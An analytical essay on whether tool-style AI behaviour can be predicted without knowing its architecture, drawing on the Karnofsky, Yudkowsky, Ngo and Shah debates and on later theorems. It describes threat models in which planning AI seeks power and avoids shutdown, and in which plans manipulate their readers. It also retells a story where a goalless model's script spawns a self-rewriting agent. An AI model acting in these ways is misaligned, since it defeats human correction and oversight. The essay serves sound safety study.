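# How far the behaviour of tool-style AI can be predicted without knowing its architecture

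## What a tool-style AI is and what counts as its architecture

A tool-style AI is a system that returns answers, forecasts or plans for people to use and does not itself act on the world to reach a goal. Examples include a route planner, a chess program that prints its best move, and a chatbot whose output a person reads before deciding what to do. An agent, by contrast, chooses actions and carries them out over several steps towards a goal. People who worry about very capable AI have argued since the early 2010s over whether tools would be safer, and for most of that time the machines they were discussing did not exist. Some claim to know how any sufficiently capable tool would behave, whatever its design. Others reply that such claims hold only for a given design, such as the language models behind today's chatbots. Judging between these positions is hard without a definition of a tool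 that assumes no particular design and some agreement on what "the design" refers to.

### Karnofsky's definition

According to the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, the term "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that studied how to make superhuman AI safe. One of his objections, which a forum member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed a general AI would be an agent.

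In his definition, both kinds of system first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, stating what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions also score well.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. The program gains nothing if the user takes the route, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anybody. A year earlier, in an exchange with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he had sketched a general-purpose version in a few lines of code. One routine turns the user's request into a scoring rule. A predictor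 uses fixed data to forecast the outcome of each possible action. A loop keeps the action that scores highest, and a last routine reports it. Karnofsky thought only the predictor would have to do anything that existing people and software could not, and when he asked Tallinn which part worried him, Tallinn also picked the predictor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that a plan can be dangerous even if the program only displays it. Deciding whether a given system is a tool is also harder than the maps example suggests.

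### Oracles, and an ideal optimiser with a monitor

The concept closest to a tool AI is the oracle. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition limits the system's output but does not specify how the system picks its answers. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom later wrote in his book *Superintelligence* that an oracle could be a tool with nothing agent-like about it, or a rational agent that can act only through its answers.

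Karnofsky had the second picture in mind when he insisted that a tool is not an oracle. The oracles he had read about were either hostile agents in a box or agents carefully built to want to be helpful, while his tool was supposed to have no desires. He did not use the terms strictly, and had told Tallinn that he thought of his maps-style AI as a form of oracle. The two remarks are consistent if "oracle" refers to the channel through which a system delivers its output and "tool" refers to how the system produces that output.

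A hard case from the 2012 discussion shows why the difference matters. Suppose somebody disconnects every output except a monitor from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The question is whether the result is a tool. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI as taking turns with its environment. AIXI sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. AIXI forecasts by considering every program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program of n bits a weight of 2 to the power of minus n, so shorter programs count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run this calculation in full, but AIXI's definition is exact, which makes it good for testing other definitions.

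An AIXI whose only output is a monitor is an oracle of some sort. By Karnofsky's definition it is still an agent, because what it displays is its action. It scores every possible screenful by the reward it expects to follow, so it will display a false sentence if it expects more reward from that than from a true one. A tool scores the actions it might describe, finds the best, and passes the description to a display routine that does not choose its output for the effect it will have. One could rebuild AIXI this way, with the same monitor and computing power, and it would then count as a tool.

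The line blurs again when P involves the reader. In the comments under *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong's 2012 critique of the definition, one participant pointed out that if P covers how the operators would respond to seeing a plan, then a plan's value depends on the effect of producing it. Another replied that a tool does not try to produce output that maximises P; it only reports which plans have a high P. The two were in effect describing different programs. A program asked for a plan to build a bridge could score each plan by how sturdy the bridge would be if the crew followed the plan, in which case persuasiveness would not affect the score. If it instead scores each plan by how likely a sturdy bridge is to exist after the crew has read the plan, a persuasive plan can score higher than a plan for a sturdier bridge. Both programs print a plan and stop, so inspecting the cables would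 not distinguish them.

Karnofsky's definition also applies only where programmers can separate the calculating step from whatever comes after. He suspected, though not with high confidence, that intelligence always involves listing actions and scoring them before executing any, and he granted that some routes to general AI, such as a black-box copy of a human mind, might rule out a tool mode. Language models fit the condition badly, because nobody wrote a scoring routine or a separate reporting routine for them. A behavioural definition (the system hands its output to people and takes no action of its own) covers both Google Maps and a chatbot. However, it leaves open whether the system selects its output for the effect on the reader, which is what one would most like to predict.

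### How a transformer language model works

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* calls the general type a Predictor, a system that takes a body of data and returns a probability distribution over possible future data. Most large language models use the transformer architecture, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention scores, for every position in the text, how relevant each earlier position is. It converts these scores into weights that add up to one, takes the weighted average of the information at the earlier positions, and adds the result to the current position's list. A small network then processes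 each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process to produce the next token.

Two features of this loop matter for prediction. The model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps for each token. The only things carried from one token to the next are the text so far and intermediate results the model computed from it. A long calculation therefore has to go through the text, which is why models do better on hard problems when they write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

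The numbers that govern the layers, also called weights, start out random. During training, the model predicts each next token in existing text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The result is a model that continues documents. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on sample conversations, on people's ratings of its answers, and often on mathematics or programming problems where software can check the result. Ratings depend on how an answer affected a reader, while the penalty in the first stage depends only on existing text, so the question raised by the two bridge programs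 also arises in training.

### Five things that "the design" can mean

Someone who says that a prediction "depends on the design" may mean any of five things, each of which can change while the others stay the same.

| Part of the design | What it covers | A change to this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The fixed structure of the computation: layers, memory, connections | Replace attention with a memory of fixed size that summarises everything read so far, as in a state-space model |
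| Training objective | The quantity that training pushes up or down | Reward high ratings where the old objective penalised prediction errors |
| Training data | The examples that the model learns from | Swap web forums for court records |
| Training procedure | How training gets from data and objective to finished weights: starting point, order of examples, size of each adjustment, length | Shuffle the same data into another order, or stop halfway |
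| Scaffold | Ordinary software around the model that feeds its outputs back to it and gives it tools | Let a program execute the commands that the model writes |

The scaffold deserves more attention than it usually gets in arguments about what kind of system something is. Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed one before anyone used the word for language models. Tallinn imagined a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks an oracle which packets to send to the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. This short loop makes an agent out of an unchanged oracle. Karnofsky conceded that adding such a loop would probably be easy, but replied that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to do. Others saw plenty of temptation, much of it commercial, as in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to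 Be Agent AIs*. Tallinn's example shows that the same weights can be used in a tool or an agent, so knowing that a system is a transformer does not tell you which of the two it is.

### Three grades of generality

An architecture-independent prediction is a claim about behaviour whose premises mention no particular architecture. Such predictions vary widely in how ambitious they are, and can be divided into three grades.

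*Universal* predictions are true of every possible system. Mathematicians have proved that some positions of the Rubik's Cube take at least 20 moves to solve, so no system will ever display a working 19-move solution to one of them. Tallinn wanted to know what an oracle would do if asked whether a given program will ever halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question correctly for every program. No predictions are more secure than these, but they are facts about the problem, and we learn very little about the machine from them.

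People have also made much more substantive universal claims. *Superintelligence 15* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because good answers are a tiny target among all possible outputs. Karnofsky found this vague, with some justification. If any process that reliably hits a small target has a goal, then a pocket calculator has one, and having a goal doesn't imply trickery. If a goal is a preference about what happens in the world after the answer, the argument needs a further step to show that the AI must have one.

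*Competence* predictions are true of every system that performs well at some task. Where there is only one fastest route, every planner that always finds the fastest route will show it, so you can predict the output without seeing any code. But real planners approximate. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky brings up weighted A*, a search method that runs faster than an exact search but guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best. If the factor is 1.5 and the fastest route takes 40 minutes, any route of up to 60 minutes satisfies the guarantee, and the details of the algorithm determine which one appears. He expected a general AI's answers to depend likewise on both its goal and which solutions its algorithms could easily produce. Good performance narrows the range of possible outputs, and the design determines which of the remaining ones appears. A reader's gloss on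 Bostrom in *Superintelligence 16*, that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, is also a competence prediction, because it applies only if the search is strong enough.

*Typicality* predictions are claims about most of the systems that a given kind of training would produce. The natural reading of "most" is that the behaviour would appear in the large majority of runs if you repeated the training many times with different random starting weights and the examples in a different order. One exception does not refute such a prediction. Testing one is expensive, since few organisations can afford to train a large model more than a handful of times. A test that uses only transformers supports the prediction only for transformers.

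Universal predictions hold however a system was trained, but a lower-grade prediction can depend heavily on training even when it doesn't depend on architecture. One example is the prediction that a good next-token predictor will continue a question with whatever usually follows such questions in its training text. There is solid reason to believe this of any architecture with enough capacity, because the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose a developer trains two models with the same architecture, objective and procedure, one on help forums, where a question usually precedes an answer, and the other on exam papers, where a question usually precedes the next question. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", the forum model will probably continue with "Canberra" and the exam model with a question about the capital of Canada.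 Someone who had read both collections could predict these results without knowing anything about attention, but nobody could predict them from the architecture alone.

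## The argument that the plan is dangerous whatever produced it

In 2012 Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that a plan can be dangerous even if the program only displays it. He defended a fuller version of this claim in late 2021, when his institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hosted a series of written conversations about the risks of advanced AI and published the logs. Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, opened the series in September. Ngo was the more optimistic of the two and spent much of the exchange trying to find out why Yudkowsky was not. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety research, then reduced the argument to numbered steps. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* records their debate over both its wording and its substance.

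Yudkowsky asked readers not to call this his main argument, since he had fitted it to Ngo's questions. With his corrections, and in slightly different words from the summary that Shah (2022) published, it runs as follows:

1. Plans that change the world a great deal come from consequentialist planning, which means forecasting what each option would lead to and searching for options that lead to a target outcome. (The term has nothing to do with the moral theory of the same name.)
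2. Developers keep whatever gets impressive results, and this selection eventually produces systems that plan in this way.
3. The selection does not settle which outcome the plans aim at, and for most outcomes a strong plan includes gaining power and avoiding shutdown.
4. A strong plan aimed at the wrong outcome is dangerous even if people carry it out.

Yudkowsky concluded that we should expect a catastrophe by default, and he insisted on the words "by default". None of the premises mentions an architecture, so the argument is architecture-independent in form. However, when Ngo paraphrased him as holding that an AI "will need" a general search to do very difficult tasks, Yudkowsky objected that hardly anything is necessary across all possible designs. He was talking about the designs that current techniques would stumble on first. The premise about selection is therefore a prediction about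 typical designs, which a few carefully built exceptions would not refute.

### Strong plans and search

In Yudkowsky's most general description, a planner predicts the result of a candidate action x, written f(x), gives that result a score, U(f(x)), and searches for an x with a high score. Karnofsky's tool does the same search and then reports what it finds. So both men expected a tool to search, but they disagreed about whether the danger comes from the search or from what the system does afterwards.

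Yudkowsky thinks strong plans need a search because the world is complicated, and even a simple goal can require complicated actions. He asked Ngo to compare a person who pursues a goal with a book of regulations. To do as well as the person, who watches events and works out what to do next, the book would need a separate rule for every possible situation, and nobody could write or memorise it.

The search doesn't have to be deliberate. A cat catches mice from many starting positions, so something in the cat must be finding movements that end with a caught mouse. Yudkowsky did not claim that the cat does this by imagining and comparing options. Past hunts, successful and failed, have adjusted many small parts of its brain, which now produce the right movement by something closer to looking it up. He also asked people to imagine a broken time machine with no mind, which emits whatever output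 will in fact lead to more paperclips. He thought it would be as dangerous as a superintelligent paperclip maker, because the danger depends on how strong the search is, however it works.

This broad usage lets Yudkowsky apply the word "consequentialist" to a neural network in which nobody can find a scoring loop. But if every system that reliably gets results counts as a consequentialist, the premise is close to true by definition. We then can't infer from it what else the system will do, so the argument depends on the other premises.

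Ngo looked for examples of impressive thinking that involves no search for outcomes. He suggested the visual cortex, which recognises objects, and a hypothetical AI that becomes far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that the visual cortex plausibly does little searching, but added that no animal consists of a visual cortex alone. He also thought a machine might prove a very hard theorem by memorising an enormous number of shallow patterns, with a separate program directing the search. He thought science was much more dangerous than theorem-proving. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments, which means searching for set-ups with particular effects, and people rather than a proof checker have to judge the result.

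Shah strongly agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning. He expected AI systems to develop it gradually, as their rules of thumb became less shallow, whereas he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change from a collection of heuristics to a real planner. If Shah is right, people will be able to study many intermediate systems before any system makes dangerous plans.

Yudkowsky did not think the language models of 2021 planned in the relevant sense. He described GPT-3, OpenAI's transformer language model, as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that adding more layers would not be enough to reach general AI. One of his reasons was that nobody could make GPT-3 search deeper by changing a setting, as one can with DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. He said he could be wrong, and models that write a long chain of thought before answering have since gained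 something close to such a setting. Although his premises leave out architecture, he used facts about it to judge which systems they applied to and how soon.

### Selection for results

To explain why training for results would produce general planners, Yudkowsky used the example of a system trained to drive red cars. It could very nearly drive blue cars too, even if its developers didn't want that, because driving does not depend on the paint. He believed that designing a complicated machine and outmanoeuvring people overlap to a similar degree. A hard problem contains many subproblems, and a search through possible systems will usually find one set of habits that works for all of them before it finds a separate trick for each. His evidence was that natural selection rewarded our ancestors for things like chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brains went on to build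 nuclear power stations, which selection had never rewarded.

Ngo replied that humans are a poor guide to neural networks. The human genome is too small to hold what parents know, so every child has to learn it again, which favours very general learners. Our ancestors also had to survive and compete, which rewarded an interest in power. A network trained on mathematics faces neither pressure. Ngo proposed comparing how much extra reward a system that designs tiny machines would get from modelling people with how much it would get from becoming better at engineering. Yudkowsky answered that this is the wrong test, because humans did not get their engineering ability from rewards for engineering.

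Yudkowsky and Ngo each also had a theory about the other's mistake. Yudkowsky thought that people who don't know what two skills have in common will imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo pointed out that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, because people who don't know how skills work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, who would be too quick to assume that every thinking being can both see and hear.

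Neither bias settles the matter, so one has to look at cases. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, had expected AI to need separate training in many domains. GPT-3 needed much less such training than even Yudkowsky had predicted. Ngo took this as evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's, but he also took GPT-3 as evidence against Yudkowsky, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing any goal. Later that month, Ngo opened a write-up of his case by noting that AIs nowhere near general had already solved several of the field's "grand challenges". One such system is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky said he had foreseen that a superintelligence could solve that problem, but not that a system this narrow would do it by 2021.

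These cases suggest that some skills develop together and others don't, and nobody in the exchange had a method for predicting which would. The human case is also a single run of a process that differs from gradient descent in ways Ngo could list. It shows that selecting for results can produce a general planner, but the premise is that it usually does.

### What the plans aim at

If training does produce a strong planner, its developers would presumably train it to aim at something they like. Ngo thought that a system could learn a goal such as obedience about as easily as a goal such as making paperclips, if its training data rewarded obedience often enough. Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection rewarded only the spread of genes, yet produced people who mostly don't think about spreading them. He said that selecting hard for one thing gives you other things that went along with it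 in the training environment. Ngo named the usual worry about AI, that a system will aim for high ratings from people instead of what those people want.

Shah challenged this part of the argument most directly. He worried about consequentialist planning only if it had a bad target, and he thought there was a real chance that the target would be good enough without much special effort. He and Yudkowsky discussed an AI that drafts replies to emails and tweets, which a user marks as good or bad. Its developers hope that what it learns will still guide it when it designs microscopic machines. Yudkowsky expected the planning ability to carry over to the new domain, but not the good behaviour. Shah saw no particular reason to expect safety, but no strong reason to expect disaster either. In most of the cases they discussed, he denied only that the system was "overwhelmingly likely to be unsafe."

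This argument is about the burden of proof, and much of the dispute depends on it. An engineer would rightly refuse to risk the world on a method that nobody can show is safe. Yudkowsky, however, was predicting disaster. A list of ways a method might fail is a reason to put the chance of disaster above zero, but being nearly certain of disaster requires a reason to think the method would normally fail.

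Yudkowsky argues that good planning conflicts with corrigibility, which means letting people correct you or shut you down even when they built you slightly wrong. A planner that aims at almost any outcome has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it won't reach the outcome once it is off. Later theorems on power-seeking are attempts to make this idea precise. MIRI's researchers and their workshop guests had looked for a mathematical goal that would leave an AI willing to be shut down without making it try to force a shutdown, but they had failed to find one.

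This failure is stronger evidence about ideal agents whose goals can be written as a formula than about networks that learn their habits from examples. Shah considered a person with greatly enhanced intelligence who wants to help an alien civilisation improve its world. As far as he could see, Yudkowsky's view implies that this person could not come up with a good plan that leaves the aliens free to change their minds, and he found that hard to believe.

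### When people carry out the plan

Ngo put the case for tools to Yudkowsky by supposing an AI that makes better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked where the safety was supposed to come from. If an AI designs a dangerous molecule, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory or a person reads the sequence and types it into an email. He said that asking for a planning system that wasn't consequentialist about its plans was like asking for water that isn't wet. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which records a later conversation about the exchange, contains a similar argument that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, although people look for it in an AI that makes decisions, and that an oracle that only outputs plans that would work therefore has the same problem.

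Ngo then said that a system might work out which plan would reach a goal in a situation described to it, without choosing its words to bring anything about. He regarded this as consequentialist reasoning by something that is not itself a consequentialist. The two bridge programs differ in this respect, since only the second takes account of how the crew will react to reading the plan.

Yudkowsky accepted that the distinction makes sense and that a purely hypothetical planner might be somewhat safer, but he gave three reasons not to rely on it. First, training only on hypothetical problems might not produce such a planner. Second, giving the planner the real world as its "hypothetical" situation would bring back the dangerous system without changing anything inside it, and he said this would take only a single line of code. Third, training the planner on whether people approve of its plans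 selects for approval, which turns the first bridge program into the second.

But his argument does not need the planner to manipulate anyone. The bridge program, for example, scores plans only on sturdiness. Its best plan may take stone from the hill that protects the village from floods, because nobody included the village in the score. The crew can then cause the village to flood just by following the plan faithfully.

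Ngo suggested that training might keep the manipulative part of a plan small, producing a system that spends 99% of its time on the engineering problem and 1% on how to influence the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought that 1% would be lethal in a system that designs microscopic machines, and that the system would not divide its thinking this way anyway. Ngo also proposed restricting the system to short, high-level descriptions. Yudkowsky replied that he could already write a safe program of that sort, which would print a message telling Ngo to go and save the world. He argued that a short plan is useful only if it was hard to find, and that the danger comes from the process of finding it.

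Shah's objection, which is harder to answer, is that a written plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people executing it do not notice where it leads. Writing plans down therefore raises the level of intelligence at which a system becomes dangerous, even if it does not remove the danger. An engineer who saw the line about the hill would stop and ask about the village. Yudkowsky's preferred example, however, is a plan for building microscopic machines, which might consist of megabytes of instructions for placing atoms, and no human can check what they all do.

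Both men can be right, because some plans are easy to check and others are impossible to check. Shah gave examples of useful help, such as an AI that inspects another neural network and labels its parts in words, or rewrites it as readable code. Yudkowsky said that such an assistant would not help enough, though he did not predict that it would kill anyone. He believed that someone would have to use AI for a drastic act that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI, and that any system able to plan such an act would be dangerous. His argument depends heavily on the belief that the world needs such an act. Someone who only wants to know how a tool will behave has no reason to exclude tools too weak to plan one.

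### The best of a thousand plans

One part of the argument can be put into numbers. Yudkowsky's remark about hard selection is a version of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Imagine a planner that generates 1,000 plans and displays the one with the highest score. The score of each plan is its true value plus an error:

score = V + E

Let V follow a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that 0 is the value of an average plan. Let E be an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²). The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the winning plan has an expected score of 3.24 × √(1 + s²). On average, a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of any score is true value and the rest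 is error. Multiplying the two gives the winner's expected true value:

3.24 / √(1 + s²)

If the errors are as large as the real differences between plans, s is 1. The winning plan has an expected score of about 4.58 and an expected true value of about 2.29. The user will be disappointed to get only half the predicted benefit, but the plan is still much better than average. More searching still helps, and among a million plans the winner's expected true value rises to about 3.44.

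All of this assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, in which very large errors are extremely rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed instead, huge ones occur now and then. For example, if the error exceeds any number t above 1 with probability 1/t², one plan in 100 has an error greater than 10, and one in 10,000 has an error greater than 100.

| Error in the score | Expected true value, best of 1,000 | Expected true value, best of 1,000,000 |
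|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 2.90 | 4.35 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2.29 | 3.44 |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 1.02 | 1.54 |
| Heavy-tailed, exceeds t with probability 1/t² | about 0.08 | about 0.003 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans typically has a score of nearly 40, and almost all of that is error. The planner has in effect picked the plan it overestimated most. Comparing a million plans instead raises the top score much further, but the chosen plan is slightly worse.

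However, a worthless plan is not necessarily dangerous. In the table, selection at worst returns a plan about as good as one picked at random. For selection to cause active harm, the plans that the planner overrates most have to be bad ones. Suppose the errors are normal with standard deviation 3 and have a correlation of −0.5 with true value. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans then has an expected true value of about −0.61, so the user would do better to pick a plan at random. Something like this could happen if a planner learned its scores from people's approval, and the easiest way to get a very high score was to hide a serious defect.

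The arithmetic holds for any system that picks the top scorer, whatever its architecture, but using it to predict behaviour requires knowing the size and distribution of the errors and how they relate to harm. Those depend on what data the scoring rule came from, how much the candidates differ from that data, and how many candidates the system compares. A chatbot that samples a single answer does not run this search when it replies, though its training may have selected for answers that people overrate. Yudkowsky's argument works only if the errors get worse under strong search, and that depends on the system's design.

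### A text predictor asked for paperclips

Yudkowsky's planners search for outcomes. In the 2022 story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the pseudonymous writer Veedrac tried to show that a system that doesn't do this could pose the same danger. The story is about a language model with better intuition than any human. It has no goals, keeps no memory between calls, and can do roughly ten seconds' worth of human thought in one pass through its layers. It has no information about which computer it is running on.

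Suppose you ask a tool-style AI for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it tells you to buy them online. You ask for a better way, and it gives you a short script to run. The script prompts the AI for a list of ideas for getting paperclips, then prompts it for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

In the story you read the script, understand it and decide not to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if you had. The script might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. But one of its calls to the model might have returned a suggestion to coordinate the whole effort better, and another might have returned code to do so. The programs could then have rewritten themselves, recorded their results in a database and shut down their less efficient copies. Together they would have formed an agent that nobody designed, even though the model they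 ran on still had no goals.

Several steps in this story rely on facts about GPT-like models. The model outputs text, and some text is also a working program. Its training data included a great deal of code, along with descriptions of what language models can do. Its prompt includes the fact that the conversation involves a language model, which is the only reason "call the model again" is an option. Each call is short and leaves no memory behind, so the script has to supply the persistence. The script's mistake also fits the design, since the model has to guess the name of the command that runs it.

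Two steps in the argument assume only that the system gives good answers. One is that running many attempts at once is an effective way to get paperclips. The other is that a good answer to a loosely worded question can have consequences the questioner would hate. These steps would apply just as well to a state-space model or a very clever person. But they lead to a script only if the system's answers can contain scripts. A route planner with perfect judgement will never suggest one, because it can only display routes.

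The argument is weakest where it moves from text prediction to good answers. Training on existing text rewards a model for giving the likely next word, and the likely reply to a question about paperclips is an ordinary one. Veedrac acknowledges that nothing in training selected for answers so much better than the training text, and explains the script by saying that training left the model with "a small sliver of general optimality". The story gives no mechanism to support this high-level intuition about training. Further training that rewards a model when its answers work does select for effective answers, so the story fits a model trained that way better than the one it describes.

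Veedrac also concludes that all models will end up killing people by means of agents, whatever they start out as, which goes far beyond the script. The story supports the more modest but still useful claim that a system with no goals can give its user an agent, and that checking the system for hidden goals would not have revealed this in advance. Companies have since built such loops on purpose. The user's refusal to run the script also matters more than the story's moral suggests, because a tool that prints a bad idea leaves someone with a chance to reject it.

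### Whether "consequentialism" predicts anything

In their next recorded conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about what kind of theory this was. Ngo wanted successful predictions that someone had derived from it before the facts were known. Yudkowsky offered very simple ones: people want some things more than others, they expect some things more than others, and they look for another way to make money when a regulation blocks one. Ngo objected that any theory can "predict" what everyone already knows. Yudkowsky compared himself to an evolutionary psychologist who says that humans will enjoy sex. He argued that this is a real prediction of the theory, and that it is unimpressive only because people already knew it from common sense.

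He also said that there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He would have loved a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions, but compared this to wishing for ten billion dollars. Ngo thought the shortage of data made it more worrying that the theory had predicted nothing new about those two examples. People often find a theory that fits the known facts well and then overestimate how much those facts support it. Testing the theory on facts not yet known is the best protection against this.

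In a public discussion that Shah and Yudkowsky had in front of them when they talked, Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was using the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity describes how the world happens to be, and astronomers could test it by looking for Neptune where it predicted a planet. Nobody tests probability theory that way, because it describes how beliefs must fit together to be consistent. Yudkowsky placed consequentialism nearer to probability theory, since its mathematical core concerns choices that fit together. Someone who trades five apples for an item, the item for two oranges, and the oranges for four apples has lost an apple and gained nothing. He thinks training that removes such losses will push a system towards consistent goals.

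Ngo reasonably replied that before asking whether a real system is close to an abstraction, he wanted to know whether the abstraction was clear enough for that comparison. Supporters of the financier George Soros's theory of "reflexivity", and of some scientists' theories of "self-organisation", also see those ideas everywhere. Yudkowsky admitted that he had struggled to explain his concept fully. If he could not, surprising predictions would at least show that it was more than an evocative metaphor. Ngo put evolution somewhere between probability theory and gravity, and noted how easily people go wrong when they apply it to culture.

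Yudkowsky's defence works, but it limits what consequentialism can be used to predict. If consequentialism resembles probability theory, nobody should reject it for failing to produce a novel prediction like the existence of Neptune. But then we also can't use it alone to predict what a trained system will do, any more than we can use probability theory alone to work out what a gambler believes. Yudkowsky made much the same point when he said Ngo should be asking how we know that a real system ends up close to the abstraction. We can answer that only by looking at how people build and train the system.

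In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that AI could become enormously more capable by improving itself. He still believed this in 2021, but he admitted that he had missed how far AI would get first through larger networks and more computing power. He called the 2008 argument correct but about the wrong subject matter. Ngo saw no reason why the same could not be true of the argument about consequentialism.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, later offered a version that is easier to test. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), he argued that an AI's weakness at long projects and its apparent lack of desires are more or less the same fact. By "wanting" he meant only that a system keeps steering towards some target when obstacles appear. Long projects involve unforeseen obstacles, so a system has to keep finding ways around them to finish. This is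 a competence prediction that applies to any architecture, but it doesn't specify the target. A system could persist for weeks at whatever its user asked for and then stop when told to.

Ngo had imagined in 2021 that developers could keep these abilities apart by training a scientific AI only on tasks lasting hours or days, so that it would lose track of its work if it ran for a month. Yudkowsky doubted that the limit would hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model with a modified memory, had been trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens and could then handle about 4,000. The tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo, and a hundredfold one would have surprised him only a little. Both treated how far a skill extends beyond its training as a fact about particular models.

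Even the word "goal" may be too loose for such predictions. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard examine two ways of looking for goals in an AI system, by watching its behaviour and by probing its internal states. They find problems with the assumptions behind both, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. For example, you can say that the cat wants to catch the mouse, that it wants food, or that it has many habits that happen to end in caught mice, and all three may fit every hunt you have watched.

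If they are right, nobody can check the prediction that "a sufficiently capable tool will be goal-directed" as it stands. But some of what Yudkowsky and Soares expect can be restated in plainer terms. For example, two observers can block a system's first route to an answer and see whether it tries a second, even if they disagree about whether it wants anything.

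## Theorems about capable systems and arguments that count possible goals

Since 2019, several researchers have avoided the dispute over what counts as a goal by defining the term mathematically. They have proved results about any system that reaches its goals well enough, whatever its architecture. These are the most rigorous predictions of this kind available, but they hold only where their premises do. Most of those premises describe agents, so it takes some work to determine what the results predict about tools.

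### What a competent planner has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that a system cannot become good at many different tasks that take several steps without learning how its surroundings work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested in 1991 that a machine could be good at many different tasks without learning this, because the world is its own best model and the machine can keep looking at it.

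The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two available actions. In each state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The system always knows which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is an ordered list of things to bring about, such as "reach the workshop, then press the button", or a choice between several such lists. Its depth, n, is the number of items in the longest list. The failure rate, δ, is how far the system falls short of the best possible strategy. If the best strategy would reach a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the system must reach it at least 60% of the time. It must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n.

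Anyone who can ask such a system what it would do next, given various goals, can reconstruct the environment's probabilities from its answers. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the reconstructed value is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose a machine has a lever that releases a coin with some fixed probability, and a robot can pull it any number of times. You offer the robot two options: press a red button and then get at most 30 coins from its next 100 pulls, or press a blue button and then get more than 30. A competent robot presses the button that goes with the likelier result. If you start with 0 in place of 30 and raise the number one at a time, the robot will switch from blue to red at the median number of coins in 100 pulls. If it switches at 30, you can tell that the lever releases a coin on about 30% of pulls,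 without opening the robot or touching the lever.

Here is what the bound comes to in a few cases:

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 0 | 0.006 |

In the second row, the system may succeed only a tenth as often as it could, yet its choices still reveal the probability to within 0.1 because the goals are so long. In the last row, the error of 0.006 is six times the true probability, so a planner can be excellent by this measure without having learned that a rare event, such as a disaster, can happen at all.

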